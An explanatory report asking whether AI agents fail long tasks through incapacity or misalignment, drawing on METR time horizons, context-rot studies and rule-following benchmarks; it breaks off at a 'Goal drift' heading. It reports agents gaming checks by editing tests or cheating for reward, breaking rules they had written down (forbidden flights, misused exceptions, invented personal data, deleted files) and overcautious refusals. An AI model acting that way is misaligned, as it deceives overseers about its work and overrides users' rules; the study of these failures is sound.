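# Whether AI agents fail long tasks through incapacity or misalignment

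## Two explanations for failures in long runs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It runs a command, reads the result, and chooses the next command. Each round is a step, and a run is one attempt at a task. Agents fail more often as tasks grow longer. Many of those failures look like ordinary error, but some look like disobedience or cheating, and researchers disagree about how much of the apparent cheating is really error.

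It can be hard to tell whether an agent failed through incapacity or misalignment. In an invented example, a programmer asks a coding agent to repair the date handling in a billing program, and the opening message tells it to get the tests to pass but never edit them. The agent searches the files, tries a fix, runs the tests and tries again, and each step adds more text. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and its context window is the text it can take into account at once. By step 300, the rule against editing tests is one line at the top of perhaps 150,000 tokens of code and error messages, and one test still fails. At step 301, the agent opens the test file, changes the expected date to the one its own code produces, and reports that everything passes.

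The agent may have lost track of the rule. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how, as a task goes on, early constraints drift out of the active context or later subgoals overwrite them. Or the agent may still have had the rule available and broken it to get the passing score. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) describes a case that fits this explanation better. An agent had to plan a trip reaching Tokyo by 09:00 without flying. It searched the trains, found that the fastest arrived five hours late, and confirmed that no permitted option met the deadline. Only then did it begin to treat the ban on flying as negotiable. The edited test file alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened with the billing program.

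### Incapacity and misalignment

In this report, a failure is due to incapacity if the model could not do, notice, remember or understand what the task required, and due to misalignment if the model pursued something other than what its user or developer wanted. This distinction follows *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), which calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. By that definition, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator prefers them to oranges is still aligned. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) similarly separates mistakes, such as a trading system losing money because it misjudged a stock, from misaligned behavior, which comes from a problem with the system's objectives.

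"Trying" and "knowing" sound like claims about a mind, and Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of "knowing" that doesn't require experience or awareness. An AI system knows something if the system itself contains enough information to predict it. Even if the model can't put the information into words, it counts as knowing it if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect it.

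One can treat "pursuing" the same way, by asking what the agent would have done under other conditions. The edit was due to incapacity if the agent would have left the test file alone had the rule been easier to find or apply. It was due to misalignment if the model was already using the rule in its computation and the agent would have left the file alone only if the edit no longer produced a pass.

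Shah and colleagues draw the boundary differently. They count learned biases and flattery of the user as misalignment, and reserve "mistake" for harm that depends on facts the system did not have. If a model gives no weight to a rule in its context window, the failure fits neither category well. Under the definitions above it is incapacity, because the model was not pursuing anything by ignoring the rule. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, uses "misalignment" for any breakdown that a developer had to correct, including a plain failure to carry out an instruction. Counting such breakdowns is reasonable, but this definition would make the billing case misalignment whatever its cause. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects to this sort of inference because, if a bad outcome is itself the evidence of misalignment, misalignment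 explains every failure and nobody can test the explanation.

### Four observations that bear on the choice

Researchers can check whether the model can state the rule when asked, whether the failure improves the model's score, whether the failure recurs across repeated runs, and whether shortening the input or restating the rule removes it. They can rarely change one fact inside the model and rerun the task with everything else the same.

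An agent may be able to state a rule and still not have been using it, though an agent that cannot state the rule has probably lost it. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had seven models write research proposals under fixed constraints while a simulated user kept asking for improvements. The models restated the constraints almost perfectly. Yet another model, acting as judge, found that between 7.9% and 93.4% of runs departed from a constraint, depending on which model wrote the proposals. It graded most of the departures as stretching a constraint rather than flatly violating it. The constraints stayed in the context window throughout, so asking for them tested whether a model could reproduce the text on demand, which, as Kruthof notes, is not a test of memory. The question also directed the model to the constraints. *When LLMs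 Forget What They Believe* (2026) measures recall and compliance separately for this reason.

It is stronger evidence when an agent mentions the rule without being asked. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on 97 office scenarios in which the agent could fully complete the job only by breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document and the surrounding software pressed the agent to finish, 98.3% of violations came after the rule had appeared in the agent's context. In 87 of 98 violations that a judge model examined, the agent had written the rule down before acting. This makes forgetting a very unlikely explanation. Bad judgment remains possible, since many violations used an emergency option when its conditions were not met, and an agent might have misread those conditions. But the reason agents gave most often was the user's goal.

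Whether a failure raises the agent's score is weaker evidence about its cause than it seems. If the billing agent accidentally damages the program, a test fails and the agent goes back to fix it, but if it accidentally weakens a test, the tests pass and it stops. The errors left at the end of a run will therefore tend to raise the score, even if they were all accidental. A failure that doesn't raise the score could still come from misalignment. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that many attempts at cheating failed.

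Repeated runs can distinguish a stable tendency from a random lapse, but they can't show whether the tendency comes from incapacity or misalignment. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models as patient advocates, who arrange care and must get the patient's permission before sharing records. Each model ran each of 47 simulated cases three times. When a model failed to get a permission at least once in a case, it failed again in another run of that case 68% of the time. These repeated failures may reflect a shared blind spot rather than a disposition to ignore consent, because in seven of the hard cases almost every agent missed the same single permission. In one of the cases, agents got consent to deal with one medical office and then relied on it at a different clinic. Three runs are also too few to distinguish a real inclination to cheat from noise if it appears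 in only one run out of fifty.

Restating the rule seems like the cleanest test. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that one model's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth. Inserting the rules again early enough restored compliance. But Kruthof found that sending models back to their constraints helped some and not others.

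Reminders are hard to interpret because they make a rule easier to find and may also give it more authority. Lee and colleagues compared the same rule in two places and found that agents under pressure to finish broke it in 43.6% of runs when it was in a document and 8.5% when the user stated it. In one scenario, a research payment needed two signatures and had one. With the rule in a document, a small Google model (Gemma 4 12B) noted that the exception procedure was for a different situation, then used it to release the money. With the rule in the user's message, the same model kept refusing through six prompts to continue. The agent had read the rule in both versions, so visibility hardly explains the difference. Shortening the input is also hard to interpret, because it can remove the record of failed attempts along with other old text, and in the Tokyo case that record preceded the breach.

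METR ran into this problem on a real task that allowed only a small set of programming operations. Models often used forbidden operations and scored well. METR could not tell whether they had learned to do this for reward or had forgotten the instruction, so it left the task out of its count. The observations are stronger evidence in combination. If an agent writes the rule down unprompted, breaks it only where that helps, does so on most attempts and continues after a reminder, incapacity explains little of its behavior.

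### Three things called length

A task may be called "long" because it would take a human a long time, because it gives the model many tokens to read, or because it takes the agent many steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, criticizes the literature for treating the number of steps in a task and the number of tokens a model can read as interchangeable.

The number of steps in a run, the number of tokens in its context, and the time a person would need for the same task don't always rise together. A command that prints a server log can add 50,000 tokens in one step. Renaming files one at a time might take a hundred steps but very few tokens, and a person would finish in ten minutes. Software around the model can also keep the context short as the run continues. In Lee and colleagues' tests, for example, the agent summarized the earlier conversation whenever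 it grew long.

Keeping the measures separate can rule out an explanation. Vasudevan and colleagues wanted their benchmark to test planning rather than memory, so after every action they rebuilt a case file listing what the agent had found and done. Once an agent opened a general guide to obtaining consent, the guide stayed in the file. Of the runs that opened the guide, 29% still had a permission failure, compared with 39% of runs that never opened it. The runs that opened the guide had many steps, but their failures can't be explained by the guide scrolling out of view.

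### Risk per run and risk per step

Longer runs contain more misbehavior even if nothing about the agent changes along the way. Let q be the chance that an agent breaks a rule at any given step, and suppose that q is constant and that steps are independent. The chance of a clean step is 1 − q, and the chance of n clean steps in a row is (1 − q)^n. So the chance of at least one violation in the run is

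1 − (1 − q)^n.

If the chance of failure at each step, q, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over ten steps, 10% over a hundred, and 63% over a thousand, even though the agent is as reliable at step 1,000 as at step 1. The calculation is the same whether q is the rate at which a model overlooks rules or the rate at which it cheats, so a rising share of bad runs favors neither explanation. Evidence that length itself makes an agent less reliable would have to show q rising during the run.

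In Lee and colleagues' figures, pressure to finish raised violations from 32.2% to 43.6% for rules in documents, and from 4.7% to 8.5% for rules the user stated. It also raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41. If the risk per call had stayed the same, the extra calls alone would have raised the two rates to about 52% and 8.6%. So the extra calls could explain the increase without agents becoming more likely to break rules at each step. This estimate is crude because it pools models whose violation rates for document rules under pressure range from 1% to 90%. The instruction to keep going also seems to have mattered, because violations hardly rose when the software sent a notice without it.

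The risk of failing on a permission also looks fairly constant over the course of the patient-advocacy runs. In runs where the agent completed the case but failed on a permission, the first such failure came a median of 42% of the way through, and in 35% of those runs it came in the first third. A low, constant risk would put those figures near 50% and 33%, though requests for consent may well cluster early in such cases, which would make the comparison less reliable. Runs that broke a rule were longer overall, 80 steps against 56, but the gap shrank to six steps when Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same case. Most of the apparent link between length and rule-breaking therefore came from differences between models and cases.

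### Who leans which way

In a 2023 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made the best-known case for expecting disordered behavior. He proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behavior fits any single goal. Much worry about advanced AI assumes the opposite, that a more intelligent system will pursue its goals more consistently. Sohl-Dickstein observed that when the language models of the time misbehaved, they were almost never following a clear alternative goal, and that small changes in a prompt's wording could change what they did. If that holds for more capable systems, their failures should resemble industrial accidents.

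The essay's evidence was a pilot survey of volunteers with research backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some volunteers ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Within each category (living creatures, organizations and AI models), the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called this suggestive at best, since the survey collected the opinions of a small and similar group who disagreed widely about coherence. People may also judge an entity incoherent when they cannot follow its plan. And an agent can become more effective while becoming less coherent, if its ability grows fast enough to make up for the wasted effort. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) later measured incoherence directly, as the share of a model's error that varies from one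 attempt to the next.

Sohl-Dickstein calls a failure misalignment whether the system pursues the wrong goal or no consistent goal. Under this report's definitions, most failures without a consistent goal count as incapacity.

METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, leans toward misalignment, but for a narrower set of cases. In a 2025 note, it said that o3, an OpenAI model, seemed misaligned with users' goals, and that the model's cheating on programming tasks was not due to misunderstanding what they wanted. Those tasks were scored automatically, so a high score was an obvious thing for a model to pursue instead.

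## Longer tasks, lower success: METR's time horizons and the kinds of error behind them

METR also produced the standard evidence that agents fail more often as tasks grow longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on software tasks and ran AI agents on the same ones. They used the results to calculate each agent's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

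### How METR measures a horizon

The study used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a person only seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 take a person between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours. A program scores every task.

Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made over 800 attempts at these tasks and spent 2,529 hours on them. For most tasks, Kwa and colleagues set the length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the time themselves. They then ran each agent about eight times on each task, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve to the results:

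p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so p is one half whatever β is.

For OpenAI's o3, the fit gave h = 110 minutes. With an illustrative β of 0.86, success reaches 80% when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, at about 22 minutes. On an eight-hour task, (480/110)^0.86 is about 3.55, so the chance of success is 1/4.55, or 22%.

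The 110 minutes are human working time, not the time o3 spent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current estimates, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Stringing short tasks together also doesn't make a long one. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

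The human time for a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real jobs from their own code and found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One job was to write simple comments in ten files. A maintainer needed less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, and the models failed in all 30 of their runs. The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. So some tasks appear longer because contractors lack background knowledge, which the agents lack too.

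### Why a constant rate of error doesn't fit

The simplest account of these failures is that a small, constant risk of error compounds over the task, as *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* suggests. If the risk is constant per minute of human task time, success halves with each additional h minutes:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Under this formula, success is 80% at about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. For o3, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 35 minutes and a 5% chance of success on an eight-hour task. But Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. Agents are less reliable on short tasks than a constant error rate would predict, and the fitted curve gives them higher success on long ones.

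The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent finds some two-hour tasks easy and others nearly impossible, its average success rate falls more slowly with length than a constant risk of failure would imply. METR's figures for GPT-5, a later OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, show this kind of split. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If each run were a coin flip, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times, but about two thirds did.

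That counts against the idea that agents fail long tasks mainly because random slips pile up. Many of GPT-5's failures were concentrated in particular tasks, and on every attempt at those tasks it seems to have lacked something they required. A consistent gap like this is still incapacity, though of a different kind from random slips.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so an agent can go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. One possible reason is that, in Kwa and colleagues' recordings of 5- to 15-minute tasks, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their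 time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Since o3's 80% horizon falls between 2 and 30 minutes, some of the gap between its two horizons may come from this uneven measure.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* found a different departure from constant risk. Its benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks in a controlled way by adding subtasks. The agents worked on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. In general, success held steady or declined gently over the first extensions and then dropped sharply, though on the robot tasks it fell steeply almost immediately. Under a constant risk, success would fall fastest at the start, because each step removes the same fraction of what remains. A late drop is expected if the risk per step rises during the run, but harder subtasks, or extensions that each add several steps, could also cause it.

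### How failed runs go wrong

Success rates don't show how runs failed, so Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, and gave each run one label.

| Main failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Incorrect mental math or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task prematurely | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
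| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeating a failed action, such as rerunning a command that has just returned an error, is a clear case of incapacity. Such repetition accounted for over a third of GPT-4's failures but had almost disappeared in o1. Other weaknesses persisted in every model. For example, when the instructions pointed to a manual for an unfamiliar interface, agents usually guessed at the commands first and opened the manual only after an error.

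Premature abandonment is harder to classify as incapacity or misalignment. It covers agents that submitted a nonsensical answer and agents that submitted a plausible one without checking it. An agent might skip the check because it wrongly believes it has finished, or because it gives little weight to whether the answer is right. The increase in abandonments from 8 to 16 doesn't show that o1 gave up more readily, because o1 solved more of the tasks and so its failures came from harder ones.

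*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* attempted the same exercise on a much larger scale, with over 3,100 runs and a language model as judge. It attributed 72.5% of failures to problems during the run: misreading the instructions, planning badly, missing a change in the environment, or building on an earlier mistake. It attributed the other 27.5% to limits in the agent's design, which included running out of memory, forgetting constraints and holding false assumptions. Planning and memory problems made up a larger share of failures as tasks grew longer.

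The evidence that the judge applied these labels correctly is modest. On a trial set of 40 failed runs, its agreement with a human annotator was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two human experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61, so the judge's high score may partly reflect one annotator's way of applying the labels.

Neither list has a category for an agent that knew a rule and broke it, which is a bigger problem for the present question. In one HORIZON example, a web agent told not to invent personal information reaches a contact form that requires a name and email address, and makes them up. The label is "false assumption", on the grounds that the agent assumed placeholder details were acceptable. In another, an agent deletes a system file after being told to leave such files alone. The label is "catastrophic forgetting", although the instruction was still in the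 agent's context. Both readings may be correct. But the first agent needed a name to finish the form, so it may have broken the rule knowingly, and a judge that must choose among seven kinds of incapacity has no way to record that.

### Where horizons stand now

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizons of leading models doubled about every seven months up to 2025. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March 2026 METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

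The interval is so wide because the model failed too few of the test's tasks. METR needs many failures to estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. It had moved to a larger set of tasks in January (METR, 2026), but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described that set as nearly saturated. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the set has few very long tasks and that the figures for how long those tasks take humans are more often guesses. Since May, METR's page of estimates has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

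In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom America, 2026).

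The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

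Cheating can also inflate a horizon, because an undetected cheat counts as a success, so METR has people review suspicious runs. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the scored successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is in dispute because of how much the model cheated.

### Scattered errors and repeated errors

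The most direct test of the incapacity reading comes from Hägele and colleagues, who asked whether a model that fails a task several times fails in the same way each time. They sampled each model's answer to each question at least 30 times and split the error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

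Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment, where an AI consistently pursues the wrong objective, and variance with something more like an industrial accident. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software bugs, and answering questions about risky attitudes such as a wish to survive. In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

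Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

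If these results carry over to agents on long tasks, most of those agents' failures should look like accidents. There are several reasons to doubt that the results support this conclusion.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so the main result may reflect difficulty and have little to do with length. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and as a control they split each model's attempts at each question by the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. This removes differences between questions, but it doesn't show that length causes incoherence. A long chain of plausible reasoning can reach more of the available answers than a short one, whoever is reasoning. A model may also reason longer because it is already unsure. Hägele and colleagues came closest to changing length directly when they raised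 the reasoning budget, but incoherence then fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

Consistent errors need not be misaligned, either. A model that has learned a false fact will repeat it in every run, and this counts as pure bias. The software tasks are measured by which tests an agent's code passes. Suppose the code passes a certain test in a share p of runs. The error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance, so the incoherence on that test is p. A test that the agent never passes therefore has an incoherence of zero, even if the agent doesn't know how to pass it. Near its horizon, GPT-5 always failed a third of the tasks, and the same calculation, pooled over all the tasks, gives an incoherence of at most 17%. On Hägele and colleagues' interpretation, those failures would look mostly like misalignment, but the obvious explanation is that GPT-5 couldn't do the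 tasks.

The measure is misleading in the opposite direction when an agent cheats only sometimes. If each run with a cheat counts as an error, an agent that cheats in half its runs has an incoherence of 0.5, and one that cheats in a tenth of them has an incoherence of 0.9. Cheating looks more like an accident the rarer it is, even if the agent deliberately broke the rules each time. And if cheating gets the code past the tests, the measure records no error at all.

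Hägele and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task. They believe their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what its designers wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve, and they think their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important.

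### What falling success shows

The growth in horizons is good evidence that agents usually fail long tasks because they lack the ability. Newer models complete tasks that older ones failed, and Kwa and colleagues found many bad plans and much faulty reasoning in the failures they read. GPT-4 typed the same broken command over and over, which is hard to explain if it could already do the longer tasks but had some other aim.

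But success can fall with length for other reasons, as it did for METR's human contractors. They were paid for up to eight hours per task, yet their 50% horizon, measured the same way as the models', was only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low. Some contractors lacked the expertise, but the payment scheme also rewarded guessing quickly, or giving up early to move on to a task with better expected earnings. Success rates alone don't distinguish the contractors who were stuck from those who chose to stop. An agent whose training rewarded quick, plausible answers could show the same decline.

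## Longer inputs, lower reliability: context rot and forgotten rules

Researchers can test one form of incapacity directly by giving a model the same task with more text around it. An agent's context grows as it works, so if models read long inputs less reliably than short ones, the agent could get worse during a run even if its goals stay the same. This loss of reliability is called context rot, and Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) measured it in 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

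### The same question in more text

Chroma's main experiments extended a standard test called "needle in a haystack". The tester plants one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. Models usually do very well on the standard version, where the needle and the question share most of their words.

Chroma varied how closely the needle's wording matched the question's. One question asked for the best writing advice the user had received from a college classmate, and one needle gave the classmate's tip to write every week. The surrounding text was either essays by the programmer Paul Graham or research papers, and Chroma checked that nothing else in it answered the question. It wrote eight needles for each topic and tested models at eight input lengths, with the needle in 11 positions.

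Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the needle (the sentence containing the answer) was worded less like the question. The needle's position made no notable difference. In short inputs, the better models found even the loosely matched needles, so they could understand the sentence and answer the question, and failed only when there was more to read. METR's time horizons can't isolate the effect of length in this way, because longer tasks also differ in other ways.

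The content of the extra text also mattered. Chroma added distractors, such as a sentence giving a professor's best writing tip instead of the classmate's. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger drops on longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. All 18 models also did better when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences. Chroma has no explanation for this result, which is surprising because a planted sentence would probably stand out more in an orderly essay.

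A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. Models saw either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't work out how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. It replied that the history didn't give the dates, but the dates were there. This comparison isolates the effect of length less well than the needle tests do, because models given the long version must also find the relevant passages, and some of the added text is misleading.

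In the last experiment, models had to copy a word repeated between 25 and 10,000 times with one different word among the repeats, such as a single "apples" among many "apple"s. Every model copied less accurately as the text got longer. The score measured errors relative to the length of the text, so a small, constant chance of error on each word wouldn't explain the decline. But models often kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit, and one such failure spoils the whole copy.

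### Outputs that look like unwillingness

Some models sometimes didn't attempt the copying task. Claude Opus 4 refused 2.89% of cases, GPT-4.1 refused 2.55%, and the small Qwen3-8B made no attempt in 4.21%. On one 5,000-word input, Qwen3-8B wrote that it was not in the mood, needed a break and might go to the beach. Refusals were much rarer in the needle tests, at 69 of 194,480 calls.

A remark like Qwen3-8B's is more likely a breakdown in text generation than insubordination, though it could be mistaken for insubordination in an agent's log. The model kept repeating the same few sentences, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced strings of hyphens and stray syllables on other long inputs.

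Opus 4's refusals were more coherent. In one, it declined to copy "San Francisco" because the request might be a test of whether it would reproduce copyrighted text. It described the text as containing 24 repetitions of the name, which matches the shortest version of the task. If that count was right, the refusal is better explained by an overcautious reading of copyright rules than by length. Chroma excluded cases where a model didn't attempt the task from its scores, so these refusals don't explain the measured decline.

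### How far the effect persists

Chroma tested models from mid-2025 and earlier, mostly on single questions rather than agent runs, and did not identify a mechanism. It published its code, but it has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells retrieval software, which selects relevant text so that a model has less to read.

The best models have since become much better at finding text in long inputs. In one test, eight similar requests are hidden in a long conversation, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives March 2026 scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens. The software developer Simon Willison reported that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in the same range as GPT-5.4.

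Other uses of long text have improved less. *LEAPS* (2026), an October benchmark, compared models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall stayed fairly steady as inputs grew, but state tracking (following something as it changes through the text) declined smoothly. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks with 128,000-token inputs but failed as the questions got harder. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test of reasoning over long, fragmented medical records, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a pass rate of only 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra's is 41.7%. That test has no short version, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from length.

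The apparent effect of length may also come from competing statements in the input. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) measured attention, the mechanism by which a model weights each part of its input, in five open models. Attention to the relevant statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while input length explained 2% to 8%. A single statement giving a rival answer multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. These models are tiny by current standards and the inputs stopped at 32,000 tokens, but the result fits what Chroma saw with distractors. It would also matter for agents, whose contexts tend to collect rival statements such as old versions of a file, errors they have already fixed, and plans they have dropped.

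### Safety rules that stop applying

A model that can overlook a date in a chat history can presumably also overlook a rule. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 103 scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before deleting any email. The agent complies, and after a stretch of unrelated conversation, the user asks it to resume the cleanup.

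Shen and colleagues ran each scenario in four versions, making 412 matched cases. The conversation in between was short or long, and the user either restated the rule on resuming or left it in the earlier history. For GPT-5.5, the share of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule was:

| | Rule restated | Rule only in earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 1.0% | 1.0% |
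| Long conversation | 1.0% | 12.4% |

A long history and an unrepeated rule caused trouble only together. Shen and colleagues count a "GHOST" event when an agent completes a long case safely if the rule is restated but unsafely if it is not. The rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 and ranged across seven models from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for the small Qwen3.5-4B.

The simpler explanation is that the agent overlooked the rule. It might instead have concluded that the rule covered only the first cleanup, but the same reasoning would apply after a short conversation, when GPT-5.5 almost never broke the rule. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a long gap might make it more natural to treat an instruction as expired.

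The "long" conversations were only about 6,000 tokens, spread over 56 to 160 turns. GPT-6 Astra can find a passage among hundreds of thousands of tokens when asked about it. But in the inbox case, the agent has to recognize without prompting that an old instruction applies to a new request. High scores on retrieval tests are therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep following its instructions.

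### Rules lost in summaries

Sometimes the rule is no longer in the agent's context. When a run gets too long for the context window, the software around the model often replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request that would break the rule. The models never broke it when they had the full history, but did so in 30% of runs after one compaction.

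Whether agents broke a rule depended on whether the summary kept it. In 81 compacted runs that Chen had three other models check, agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but broke 40% of those it dropped. When Chen gave no rule, agents did what the rule would have forbidden 47% of the time, since emailing an outside lawyer is normal for an assistant. Compaction had little effect on compliance with rules that models follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

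Lack of space is a better explanation for a model leaving out a rule than the rule being inconvenient. When Chen raised the summary limit from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%. The limits were deliberately tight, so the 30% figure may not apply to products that allow longer summaries. Developers are also looking for alternatives to compaction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement introduces a new way for its coding agent, Codex, to preserve and retrieve earlier context when the window fills.

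### Whether restoring the rule stops the violation

Chen's cleanest test used only GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. Nothing else changed, so the missing rule caused those violations, which were therefore due to incapacity.

Shen and colleagues' proposed remedy also brings the violations they measured close to zero, and to exactly zero for GPT-5.5. But it both copies the relevant rule into the current request and checks each action before it runs, blocking or repairing any that would break the rule. This check would stop deliberate violations as well as accidental ones, so the combined result is weak evidence about the cause.

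The results for the separate parts are more informative. Restoring the rule without checking actions cut unsafe completions on Qwen3.5-4B from 31.1% to 4.3%. A baseline called Prompt Reminder, which left the model to find the applicable rule, cut them only to 28.0%. If the model had known the rule but given it little weight, a general reminder should have helped more. The restored rule may also have carried more authority, as rules stated by the user seemed to in Lee and colleagues' tests.

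These experiments also gave agents little reason to break the rules. Shen and colleagues' agents could finish the inbox job properly by asking for approval, and Chen's could follow the rules by turning down a single request. But Lee and colleagues' agents could not finish their job without breaking a rule, and they often broke rules they had already written down. Restoring a rule works when the agent has lost it, but helps much less when the agent still has the rule and something else outweighs it.

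### Goal drift

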